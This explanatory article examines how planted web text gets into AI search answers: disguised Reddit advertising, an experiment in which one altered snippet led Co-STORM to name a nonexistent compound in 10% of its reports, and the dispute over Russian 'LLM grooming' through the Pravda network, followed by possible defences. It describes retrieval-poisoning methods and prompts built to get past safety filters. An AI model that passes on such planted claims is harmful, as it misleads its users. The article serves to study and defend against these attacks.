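Some companies may already be using web posts to influence AI search answers. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were using the community for "AEO" (AI-engine optimisation), which means planting text where chatbots will find it.

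A moderator later gave 404 Media an example. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about their cholesterol. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

This is good evidence that moderators saw a lot of disguised advertising, but weaker evidence of why it was posted. A link to an app can win customers among the thread's readers even if no chatbot ever finds it. Neither 404 Media article measures how often a chatbot recommended a product because of these posts. Reddit told 404 Media that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years, and that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice them.

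Zhang and colleagues measured the effect such posts could have, again in a simulation. They collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements, had a language model reword them, and gave them to Co-STORM. They altered the snippet of one Reddit page to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the false text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. This rate is lower than for most of the other topics because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same page, but it is still high for an attack that requires only one comment.

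### The dispute over the Pravda network

Governments also have motives to plant false web posts. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian stories. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It has published about 3.6 million articles, yet the German broadcaster DW says that some of its pages get only about 1,000 visitors a month. Analysts therefore suspect that the real audience is chatbots, and call the tactic LLM grooming. It could work through pretraining or retrieval.

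NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that the chatbots it tested often repeated the network's claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested chatbots a month later and found that they rarely did. The NewsGuard figures below come from DW and The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
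|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, three prompts each | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Debunked it | 48.2% | Not counted separately |
| Inconclusive | 18.2% | Not counted separately |

The two samples are similar in size but differ in content. All 15 of NewsGuard's claims had appeared on the network. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's claims, wrote five that closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and added three about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They put each question to four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 32 answers per question. Their 416 answers therefore cover only 13 topics.

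The prompts were also worded differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which probably makes a chatbot more likely to check the claim. They say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it published neither all its prompts nor its rules for sorting the answers. They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That accusation is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's count, which put 48.2% of answers in a separate category for debunking the claim, but outsiders can't check the sorting without the rules.

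The definitions are too similar to explain the gap between 33.5% and 5%. Differences in the prompts and the choice of chatbots are more likely reasons. Press coverage doesn't help decide between the two figures, because DW, The Decoder and Lawfare all report the same NewsGuard test.

### Grooming or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. If no newspaper has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a search for it may return only the sites that made it up. In their test, 34 answers linked to a Pravda site, 20 of them from the five obscure questions, 14 from the five NewsGuard claims, and none from the three well-known ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced such links for every kind of question.

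That argument works better against pretraining than against retrieval. A false page affects a search answer only when the search finds it, and it is easiest to find when nothing else matches the question. We would therefore expect links to appear only for obscure questions whether the cause was a data void, a deliberate campaign, or a campaign that benefits from data voids. The researchers attribute the links to "information gaps, not manipulation" in the paper's subtitle, but concede that they can't entirely rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps. They think this unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects.

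By the published figures, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to the Pravda network, citing it in 27% of its answers, and Grok produced the other six. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so the links can't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, just one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports".

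Neither study shows how much the network contributed. The network copies other people's stories, so a chatbot could have found the same claim on a state media site or learned it in pretraining. To measure the network's effect, someone would have to run the same searches with and without its pages, as Zhang and colleagues did with their added text.

Smaller tests also gave mixed results. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which didn't mention its links to Russia. It also found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, so a chatbot might find the same story on Wikipedia and treat it as a second source. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a test of two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot in November. Both chatbots called the claims false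 and linked to fact-checkers, who may have filled the earlier gap in reliable coverage by then.

Two tests from 2026 bear on the dispute, although neither involved the Pravda network. The hot-dog page shows that one person can deliberately exploit a data void with less than an hour's work. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that false text can also get into answers on subjects with plenty of reliable pages, such as restaurants in Austin. None of those pages said that Sol Azteca doesn't exist, because nobody publishes that sort of page. Similarly, no newspaper had reported that Trump did not have rabies. A data void can therefore be as small as a single claim, and anyone can create one by inventing something new.

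### Blocking and checking sources

Ignoring all user-written sites would have stopped the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When they blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They call this a loss of quality and argue that the score doesn't measure the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for questions about restaurants. For questions about drugs, blocking these sites looks worthwhile. But blocking Reddit would not have removed WKNA49 from DuckDuckGo's results, because anyone can also set up a website.

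Filters that look for strange text don't help, because the false snippets were slightly more fluent than genuine comments. A filter that rejected the least predictable text would have discarded the genuine comments first. Comparing finished reports didn't work either, because a report containing the fake product resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than two clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

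A language model could judge each passage before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that checking only user-written pages would require 7% to 11% more calls to the model, and checking every page would require 33% to 61% more. They don't report how many false posts this would catch. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted comment is hard to tell from a real customer's recommendation, which suggests that the model would catch few of them.

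Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should recognise data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot. A warning would suit the rabies question, for which the search found one relevant page and one irrelevant one. It would be simpler to check that each linked page contains the claim it is cited for. That check would have removed the ABC News link and shown the reader that WKNA49 was the only supporting source.
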